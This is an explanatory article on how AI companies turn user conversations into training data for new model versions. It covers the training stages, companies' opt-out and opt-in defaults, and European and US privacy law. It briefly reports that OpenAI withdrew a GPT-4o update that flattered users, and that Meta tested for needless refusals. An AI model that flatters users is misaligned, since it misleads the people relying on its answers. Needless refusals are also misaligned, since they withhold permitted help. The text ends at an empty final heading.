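# How AI companies train new model versions on user interactions

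## What a data flywheel is and how a model is updated

A data flywheel is a loop in which people's use of a product produces data for training its next version, which then attracts more use. For AI chatbots and coding assistants, the data are user logs, which record what users typed, what the model replied, how users rated the reply and what they did next. A company selects some of these records, trains a new version of the model on them, tests it and replaces the old version.

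NVIDIA's glossary page *Data Flywheel* calls this "a self-improving loop", which slightly overstates how automatic it is, since company staff decide at every stage what to keep, what to reward and what to release. Some researchers also use the term for a cycle without users. In the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent that operates computer screens, the model generates its own attempts at tasks. The better attempts become examples for the next version to imitate, and the weaker ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training. The loop through users is the older idea and the one that raises questions about privacy and about what chatbots learn from the people they serve.

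### Weights and context

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each guess, over millions of sentences, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations.

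Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. To serve millions of people at once, a company runs many copies of the model on many machines, all with the same weights. If a user in Lyon corrects a mistake, a copy that answers the same question in Osaka a minute later is just as likely to make it. Information from a conversation with one copy reaches the others only if the company logs it and trains a later version on it.

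A correction can affect later replies in the same conversation because the model reads the whole exchange so far, called its context, before it writes each reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in its context, a model can often produce the reply the user originally wanted. However, the complaint does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without it.

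Memory features also change the context a copy of the model reads. A chatbot with memory saves notes about a user and inserts them into that user's later conversations, and a system with retrieval inserts passages from documents. Other users' contexts never include the notes, and deleting a note removes it from future contexts. ChatGPT accordingly has separate controls for memory, under the personalization settings, and for whether OpenAI uses conversations to improve its models, under data controls.

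### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its abilities. The model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text and in the process picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Given a request for a recipe, it may write the recipe or three more requests for recipes, since either could plausibly come next on a web page.

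Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer prompts by imitating good replies, which people write or the company selects from other models' output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, whose example replies covered some 13,000 training prompts.

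Writing ideal replies is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two replies is better. So the contractors also ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a person would judge a reply to be. The reward model gives each reply a score. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, uses the standard formula for converting scores into predicted preferences. If *d* is the score of one reply minus the score of another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

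Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model. OpenAI, in a description that software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says it gives the model a prompt, rates the response, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. A model fresh from fine-tuning might give the time straight away in one reply out of three, and start the others with a paragraph about eggs as a source of protein. Raters prefer the short reply, so the reward model scores it higher. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the question, the short ones score above the average, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make such replies more likely. After many rounds on many questions, the model gives the time first nearly every time. It probably does the same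 for potatoes and pasta, because the same weights produce those answers. The reward reflects whether the time is correct only if the raters checked it.

Throughout this process, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. They can compare several checkpoints, release the best one, and go back to an earlier one if the release turns out badly. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

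A company does not have to start an update from the previous version of its model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over about a year, each with new post-training (the training after pretraining). It also said that post-training starts from a pretrained base model. Meta's process likewise begins by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, which the company had already released. When a company works this way, earlier conversations influence the new version mainly through the data and reward models that the company has kept.

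### One correction on its way through the loop

In a hypothetical example, a home baker asks a chatbot to convert two cups of flour into grams. The chatbot answers 480 grams, which is about right for water but twice the correct amount for flour. The baker writes back that a cup of flour weighs around 120 grams. The chatbot then answers 240 grams, but the model's weights have not changed.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from a personal ChatGPT account unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on those of business customers. If the baker has opted out or used a temporary chat, OpenAI will not train on the exchange.

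Otherwise the company's log holds the question, both replies, the correction and any rating, though the baker probably left none. Software then checks the conversation for unsafe content and personal details, such as a name or a phone number, and either removes what it finds or drops the conversation. Far too many conversations remain, so the software thins them out. At Meta, Nie and colleagues grouped user prompts by similarity of meaning and pruned those that were close together. They also capped any single AI character at 3% of the conversations in the sample and reserved at least 10% of the sample for opening exchanges. The baker's question about cups and grams could easily be dropped at this stage because there are thousands of nearly identical questions.

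If it survives, a person or an automated system has to work out what it shows about the model. The baker's message is a correction, but users are sometimes wrong, and a model trained on every correction would learn their errors. A paid reviewer can check the figure, mark the first reply as bad and write a better one. Automatic signals are cheaper but cruder. Nie and colleagues, for example, used a prediction of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, which they took as a sign of satisfaction. By that measure, the 480-gram answer did well because the baker replied at once, even though the reply was a complaint.

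The company can train on the exchange in several ways. It can use the reviewer's answer as an example for supervised fine-tuning, or use the wrong and right replies as a comparison to train the reward model. It can also keep only the baker's question, have the model in training write new answers to it, and score them with the reward model. OpenAI used this last method for InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. With this method, users supply only the questions, and the contractors who trained the reward model determine what counts as a good answer.

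Candidate checkpoints then go through tests. Meta's team ran standard benchmarks, had people compare the new version with the old side by side, and measured faults such as needless refusals, on conversations kept out of the training data. A version that passed these tests and a safety review went into an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The A/B test typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the existing one for a week.

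To release the new version, the company loads the winning weights onto every machine. The user in Osaka then gets the new version too, and it may give the right weight for flour. A single conversation has very little effect on the model, so if the answer improves, hundreds of similar exchanges are most likely responsible. The company then starts collecting logs again. Meta deployed eight versions this way between August 2024 and April 2025, or roughly one a month. The coding tool Cursor has cut the interval to hours.

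### Where the idea came from

Search engines offered the first large supply of such data. Users rarely said which results were useful, but the engines logged every click. In a 2002 paper, *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims worked out how to train a ranking on those logs. A click does not prove that a page is relevant, because people click on what they see, which is mostly the top of the list, but it does allow a comparison with the results they skipped. Someone who clicks on results 1, 3 and 7 has presumably read past number 2, which suggests that 3 is better than 2, and that 7 is better than 2, 4, 5 and 6. Trained on such pairs, Joachims's search engine outperformed Google for a particular group of users after a couple of hundred examples. Today's reward models also learn from pairs, and the same difficulty remains, since users can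 only react to the replies that the current model gives them.

Tesla applied the loop to driving. When the company launched its Autopilot feature in October 2015, chief executive Elon Musk told reporters, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) describes the process. The cars sent driving data to Tesla over their wireless connection. Tesla trained its algorithms on the data, tested them, and released the result in a later software update. The cars did not learn while driving, just as a copy of a chatbot does not learn during a chat.

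*System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent that dates back to a 2018 application, describes a way to find rare cases worth collecting. Suppose the driving network handles tunnel exits badly. Engineers train a small classifier to recognise them, using perhaps a hundred or a thousand images, and send it to the cars. The classifier uses the driving network's intermediate output to score what the cameras see. The car uploads images that score above a threshold, in one variant at most once every half hour. People label these images, and engineers train a new network on the enlarged data set and send it to the fleet.

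A patent describes what a company might do, so it is weak evidence by itself, but other sources support it. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page states that its networks learn from difficult scenarios "iteratively sourced from our fleet of millions of vehicles". Automotive Testing Technology International reported a letter in which Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing its autonomous technology in a "shadow mode" during normal driving. AIwire (2023) describes one full cycle of the loop. Early software braked for parked cars as if they were about to pull out, so Tesla searched its fleet for similar false alarms, added 14,000 videos to the training set and retrained the network.

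OpenAI brought the practice to language models with InstructGPT. Customers of the earlier GPT-3 seldom phrased their prompts as instructions, so the contractors had to write the first ones. OpenAI then put an early InstructGPT on its Playground, a web page for trying out models, and trained later versions on the prompts people typed there. It showed these users a recurring notice that their prompts might be used for training. Ouyang and colleagues left out data from customers who used the models in their own products, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered the training prompts for personal information.

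Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result shows the value of human feedback in general, and customers' prompts were only one part of the training. A second comparison is better evidence for the value of those prompts. On prompts from customers, InstructGPT beat a common baseline 73% of the time, while two versions of GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on collections of public academic tasks beat it less than 30% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the public collections did not reflect how people used the models, though InstructGPT also benefited from the contractors' rankings.

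### How much the companies disclose

Laboratories have since disclosed less. OpenAI lists users as one of three sources of training data, along with the public internet and material from partners, but gives no amounts. It also states that further training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT, without saying how many conversations go into a release or what they add to it. Nie and colleagues describe the development of conversational models as "largely opaque". Kleine Buening and colleagues write that the information in user interactions is typically discarded. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement if companies train on a small selection of interactions and discard the rest, as the volume of traffic would suggest, but outsiders cannot check.

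Public evidence therefore comes from privacy policies, incident reports and research papers, none of which were written to answer the question. Privacy policies record what a company allows itself to do, which may be much more than it does. Incident reports are more candid, but they appear only when something has gone wrong. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the flattering update, that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models' behaviour. Research papers have the most detail, but there are few of them. Meta's paper is the fullest account of a complete loop, but it concerns characters tuned to keep people chatting, so its findings may not apply to an assistant that people use for practical tasks such as filing taxes.

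## Which conversations companies use: defaults, opt-ins and opt-outs

For most people, whether a company's own rules allow it to train on their conversations depends on a setting that the company chose for them. An opt-out default lets the company train on conversations until the user turns the setting off, while an opt-in default requires the user to turn it on first. The large American developers now generally use opt-out defaults for personal accounts and opt-in defaults for business accounts.

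In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concluded that six developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all appear to train on consumers' chats by default, and that business customers are typically exempt. The Stanford team read 28 privacy policies, help pages and similar documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and classified their contents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

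King and colleagues inferred some of these findings because the companies did not state their practices directly. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice telling users of its Nova chatbot that Amazon might review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not allow users under 18. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and did not describe treating teenagers' chats differently, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on those chats too. OpenAI now states that a parent can manage the training setting of a teenager's linked account.

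The rules were also hard to find. The team had to consult six documents for OpenAI alone. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not about changes to the supplementary pages, which contain much of the detail on training.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI can use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless the user opts out, on the paid Plus and Pro plans as well as the free one. These conversations can include images and files as well as prompts and replies. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, users can turn training off without losing their chat history, using a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". People who use ChatGPT without signing in have the same switch, but it applies only to the browser they set it in.

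OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI doesn't promise to exclude earlier ones, so chats from before a user opts out may still be used for training. If the user deletes them, OpenAI removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and the user's usual settings apply.

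Rating a reply overrides the opt-out. For example, if a user who has turned training off spends an hour discussing a divorce settlement with ChatGPT, then clicks the thumbs-down button on a reply that gets a filing deadline wrong, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A version of the same help page dated 13 March 2026 did not mention this exception, though the practice may well be older than the wording.

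Two settings control whether OpenAI may train on work done with Codex, its coding agent. The ChatGPT switch covers the tasks that users give Codex. A separate setting, "Include environments", covers additional context from the software environments Codex works in. Neither turning off the ChatGPT switch nor opting out through OpenAI's privacy portal changes this second setting, so a programmer who wants to keep a project out of training has to check both settings. Voice conversations also have their own control. OpenAI makes a further exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. During sessions of one such programme, Daybreak, it may train on content from a personal account even if the user has opted out, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

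OpenAI trains on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces only if the organisation opts in. It tells developers that the same rule has applied since 1 March 2023 to its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and some customers can get approval to have their content left out of those logs.

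OpenAI gives eligible organisations free daily use of its models if they opt in to sharing their traffic, under the terms in *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The daily limit is up to one million tokens (the word fragments in which OpenAI measures use) on its larger models and up to ten million on smaller ones. Customers on the lowest usage tiers get a quarter of those amounts. Only the organisation's owner can opt in, and the organisation has to confirm that it has permission to pass the data on.

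OpenAI's default depends on whether an account is personal or belongs to an organisation. People who pay for Plus or Pro have the same opt-out default as people who pay nothing. King and colleagues' description of a two-tier system, in which paying customers get by default the privacy that ordinary consumers must ask for, therefore doesn't quite fit OpenAI.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

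Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, was the exception until September 2025. Its privacy policy allowed training on a consumer's chats only if the user had "explicitly opted in", and its standard retention period was 30 days. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). They covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of its coding agent Claude Code from those accounts, but not Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or the API. Anthropic still does not train on business customers' data unless they send feedback or otherwise give permission.

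If users allow training, Anthropic can keep their chats and coding sessions for five years. The earlier 30-day period still applies to users who refuse. Both the training and the longer retention apply only to new chats and old ones that the user resumes.

New users made their choice when they signed up, and existing users saw a pop-up window. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* (2025) describes a window with a big blue Accept button and a smaller switch for opting out. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that users had to turn off the switch, labelled "You can help improve Claude", to keep their chats out. The switch was therefore on by default, and anyone who pressed Accept without changing it gave permission. Users could postpone the decision for some weeks, but after a deadline that Anthropic moved from 28 September to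 8 October, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Anthropic presents this as a choice to take part. It writes that it will use chats "if you choose to allow us to", and *Is my data used for model training?* lists that choice next to other ways of "explicitly opting in". Wheeler (2025) and King and colleagues instead call it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's article, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, was written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The opt-out description better fits the experience of a user who clicked through in a hurry. Still, Anthropic did require a click. Users who ignored the window lost access to Claude, but Anthropic did not train on their chats, whereas OpenAI does train on the chats of ChatGPT users who never open the settings.

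Claude's opt-out also applies further back in time than ChatGPT's. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning the setting off excludes both earlier and new chats from future training. Training runs already in progress still include the earlier chats, and models already trained on them do not change.

Anthropic may use some conversations for training regardless of the user's setting. If a user rates a reply, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID and may train on it. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse. Anthropic does not use "incognito" chats, Claude's counterpart to temporary chats, to improve the model, even when the main setting is on.

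### Google, Meta, Microsoft and GitHub

Google ties training to the chat history. A setting called Keep Activity both saves a user's chats with Gemini and makes them available for training. In November 2024, Google described this setting, under an earlier name, as on by default for adults. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying help pages, updated in August 2026, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. If the setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. The user also loses the saved history and some connections to other services, including Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Opting out of training therefore means giving up more in Gemini than in ChatGPT. King and colleagues seem to have been unsure whether to count the setting as a clear opt-out, since they listed it as one in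 their table but wrote in their text that it was not.

Google also has a feedback exception. If a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any files and connected-app data in them. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Gemini's default is opt-out for chats but opt-in for audio recordings, and for video and screen-sharing in its live mode.

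Meta gives most users no way to opt out of AI training. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, though Meta promised not to use deleted content for future training. A year later, a post on X claimed that Americans could opt out through a Meta form. PolitiFact found that the form only let people report Meta AI replies containing someone's personal information.

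In the European Union, Meta began training on people's chats with its assistant and on adults' public posts in 2025, and it offered a form for objecting. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) does not make clear whether an objection covers chats with the assistant. Its summary mentions only the right to object to the use of public data. Meta does not train on private messages between friends, but in March 2026 it added a clarification that it may do so once someone in the chat shares them with its AI features, so one member of a group chat can make the others' messages available for training.

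According to the policies that King and colleagues read, Microsoft trained on consumers' conversations with its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. It excluded the contents of uploaded files but included data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements.

Microsoft's code-hosting company, GitHub, adopted an opt-out default for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, on 24 April 2026. GitHub now trains on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they object, while Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. Users who had already refused an earlier form of data collection remain opted out. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026).

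Besides what a programmer types to the assistant, the data GitHub lists include the suggestions that the programmer accepted or changed, the code around the cursor, file names, and how the programmer moves around the project. GitHub does not take code that is only stored in a private repository, but if the programmer works on that code with Copilot, the parts that Copilot processes can become training data.

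GitHub defended the change partly by saying that it matched established industry practice. Meta had made the same argument in Europe a year earlier, pointing to Google and OpenAI. None of the six companies that King and colleagues compared has been an exception to this practice since Anthropic gave up its opt-in rule.

The table gives the main rules for each product. A dash means that the rules described here leave the point open.

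| Product and date of rules | Training on personal accounts | Training on business accounts | How to opt out | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November–December 2026 (OpenAI) | On by default | Off unless the organisation opts in | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude, July 2026 (Anthropic) | Switch already on in the 2025 pop-up | Off unless the customer sends feedback or gives permission | Turn off model improvement in the privacy settings | Up to five years with training on; 30 days with it off |
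| Gemini, August 2026 (Google) | On by default for adults | Separate terms may apply to work and school accounts | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years after human review |
| Meta AI, 2024–2026 (Meta, Axios) | On by default | — | Objection form in the EU; no opt-out in most countries | No fixed limit |
| Microsoft Copilot, May 2025 (King and colleagues) | On by default for adults | — | Opt-out available | Not indefinitely |
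| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 (GitHub) | On by default | Off | Opt out under "Privacy" in the settings | — |

### The dispute over opt-out defaults

The companies' main argument for an opt-out default is that it gives them data from all sorts of people. Meta says its models need to learn dialects, local knowledge and the ways different countries use humour. Microsoft told Copilot users that more diverse conversations would help its models serve more languages and regions. The argument is statistically sound, because people who volunteer their data through a settings menu are unlikely to be typical. If most of them are programmers, the next model may get better at debugging while learning little about how a pensioner in Porto asks about a gas bill. An opt-out default keeps the pensioner in the sample, and everyone who uses the new version benefits, including those who opted out.

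There is little published evidence for this argument. GitHub reports that training on interactions of Microsoft's own employees brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, but it gives no figures. It expects data from more varied users to help Copilot with more varied tasks, which is plausible. But the reported gains came from one company's staff, so they are evidence that interaction data is useful, but not that GitHub needs it from everyone by default. Anthropic, which had until then developed Claude under an opt-in rule, promised better coding, analysis and reasoning when it changed its terms, but it didn't estimate the size of the gain either.

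The need for a large quantity of data is a weaker reason for the default. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so if 1% had opted in, OpenAI could have used conversations from seven million people. Meta, as described earlier, discards near-duplicate prompts because it has more than it can use. Volunteers are less likely to be representative of all users, but an opt-out pool is skewed too, because it excludes the business accounts many people use for work. A company could also pay people from groups missing from its data, much as OpenAI already gives API customers free tokens.

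The case against opt-out defaults is that they give companies permission without much evidence that users consent. King and colleagues argue that most people leave defaults alone, particularly when a setting has no visible effect on the screen, and that few people read or understand privacy policies. They also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone" because they think it makes refusal feel selfish and omits the risks. They say the stakes are higher than with a search engine because people explain themselves in conversation. In their example, a user discloses being HIV-positive and, while asking for advice, also reveals how the infection happened.

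How many people switch training off is unknown. King and colleagues rely on general research on defaults, not on a count of chatbot users, and the companies' data policies include no figures. Even a count would not distinguish users who are content to share their chats from those who have never heard of the switch. Researchers could learn more by asking users whether they know what their setting is, or by showing randomly chosen groups the same window with the switch on, off, or not yet set. If far fewer people agreed when they had to pick an answer themselves, much of the permission that companies now hold would be due to the default.

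King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in for all consumers and ban the collection of children's data by default. A milder change would be to make users choose, with neither answer preselected. Anthropic's pop-up came close to this, since every user had to respond, but its switch was already set to one answer. Without that preset, the company would probably have received fewer conversations, but it could have said with more confidence that the people who supplied them had agreed. Current legal requirements vary by country, and in Europe they depend on whether a company needs consent at all.

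## What privacy law requires before chats become training data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Personal data means any information about a person who can be identified, which covers most chats stored with an account. The bases that matter most for training a chatbot are consent and legitimate interests.

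Consent must be informed, freely given and expressed by a clear action, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about cookies that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A training setting that is on by default would probably fail for the same reason, so a company that wants an opt-out default in Europe generally has to rely on legitimate interests instead.

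That basis allows a company to use data without asking, provided it passes a three-step test. First, the company's purpose must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the data must be necessary for that purpose, with no less intrusive way of achieving it. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. The main guidance on how the test applies to AI is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators.

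People also have a right to object under the GDPR, but they have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. An opt-out switch that people can use without giving reasons goes further than this, and the EDPB counts it as an extra safeguard that can help a company pass the third step.

### A chat about a friend's illness

Suppose a woman in Bologna asks a chatbot what to cook for her friend Paolo, who teaches maths at the village school and has just started chemotherapy. She has left on the setting that allows training on her chats, and the company wants to train its next model on this one.

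The company can easily show a legitimate interest, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example. Necessity is harder to show. The company may need real questions about cooking for people in chemotherapy, but it does not need Paolo's name or job to teach a model which foods are easy to keep down, so an unedited copy of the chat would probably fail the necessity test. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with fake ones. An edited copy might pass, although a maths teacher at a village school is easy to identify even without a name.

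The woman is in a much better position than Paolo in the balance because she has an account, the company has told her about training, and she can turn it off. But the EDPB does not accept a passage in a privacy policy as proof that users expect their data to go into a model. It also tells regulators to consider whether the data will only adapt the service to one user or change it for all customers, as training does.

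Paolo could not opt out because the switch is in his friend's account. Turning off training in an account of his own would protect only his own chats. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Paolo can object or ask for erasure, but he would first have to find out that the chat exists.

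The details of his illness are also health data, which the GDPR prohibits companies from using unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and his friend cannot consent for him. The Court of Justice has also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set. Read literally, this ruling could bar a company from using an entire chat because of one mention of chemotherapy, and any large collection of user logs contains many such mentions. The EDPB cites the ruling but leaves health data out of its analysis, so its opinion does not resolve what may be the most serious legal difficulty with training on chats.

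It does not settle the balance for ordinary chats either. The EDPB cites a 2023 case in which the Court of Justice accepted that a company could have a legitimate interest in improving its product. But the court doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the data use and that users could not reasonably expect it. The case concerned Meta combining data from its own services with data from other websites and apps. A chatbot company with a clearly visible switch has a better argument, at least regarding the account holder.

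### Cases in Europe

In the best-known case, Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to the Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante charged that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started using personal data. Other charges concerned an unreported data breach, the privacy policy and missing age checks.

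The court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice from OpenAI's law firm, says the court also annulled an order to run a media campaign about AI training. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the court found Italy had no authority to judge the company and did not clear it of wrongdoing. The GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator where a company has its main EU base. OpenAI had no EU base when the investigation began, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time of the fine. The ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training.

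The Garante has also acted against the makers of companion chatbots. In 2025 it fined the maker of Replika €5 million and opened a separate investigation into how the company had trained its model. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000. *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, lists violations including a deficient privacy notice, a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors, but none involving training.

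Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X, whose users' posts helped train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training on Europeans' public posts. X suspended the practice, and in September it agreed never to train on the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The commission then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models. In April 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on public posts.

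That inquiry seems to have still been open in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the Rome ruling, lists only one fine, the annulled one against OpenAI. It omits the fine against Replika, but it probably would not have left out a decision against X.

Meta has had more success in court. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in urgent proceedings to stop it from training on adults' public posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. The Grok and Meta cases are only a partial guide to chats, because people who post in public have less reason to expect privacy than someone asking a chatbot for advice about a sick friend.

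### The proposed change to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR recognising developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to show that using the data is necessary and balance the interests involved, and people would get an unconditional right to object.

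The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, at first rejected the article. A draft of 15 April 2026 left it out (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), as did another of 21 May. On 21 October, however, the Council adopted a position that includes it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The article cannot become law until the two institutions agree on a text. The separate part of the package that changes the AI Act has been in force since July 2026.

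The privacy campaign group noyb argues that the Council's text would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the text would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, as well as chats from decades ago. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text more narrowly. On this reading, companies would still have to weigh people's interests, because the legal basis the new article refers to requires it, and people could still object. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, welcomes the change. Its *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the change removes legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe.

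Given Cornelißen's account, noyb's claim that there would be virtually no restrictions seems overstated. But noyb is right that the article would help companies in cases like Paolo's, where the person never dealt with them. The Council also relies on the existing right to object, which requires people to give reasons, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional right.

Cornelißen describes a narrow exception for health data. Companies could not collect it on purpose, but data collected incidentally could remain in the training data. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties. The mention of Paolo's chemotherapy would then no longer make the whole chat unusable, though a company that noticed it would have to remove it.

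### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company usually needs no legal basis for training on chats. It does have to keep its promises, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, the FTC warned that such practices may include starting to use customers' data for AI training and telling them only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to the company's terms.

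The warning was guidance, but the FTC had already applied the principle behind it in 2004, when it settled a case against Gateway Learning. The company, which sold educational products, had promised not to share customers' data, shared it anyway and then rewrote its privacy policy. Anthropic's 2025 change carries less risk under this principle than unannounced edits to help pages do, because Anthropic told users about the change and left dormant chats out.

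A case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is closer to chatbot training. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's voice recordings for years and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests. The recordings were useful for improving Alexa's speech recognition. The settlement bars Amazon from creating or improving products with voice data that customers have asked it to delete.

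Around twenty US states have general privacy laws. Most give people the right to see and delete their data and to opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. These opt-outs seldom help when a company trains a model on its own users' chats, because that usually involves neither a sale nor targeted advertising. Some states, including Virginia and Colorado, require consent for sensitive data such as a health diagnosis. Newer laws focus on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Since July 2026, companies covered by Connecticut's privacy law have had to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

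American courts can also stop a company from deleting chats. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that users might be deleting evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats in the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including deleted and temporary ones, and most use of the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out any storage.

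OpenAI's duty to save new data under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. OpenAI said that it stored these logs separately, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that the order did not change which chats it trained on. By that account, users who had opted out of training stayed opted out, but for more than four months, deleting a chat did not erase it. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

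### Erasure after training

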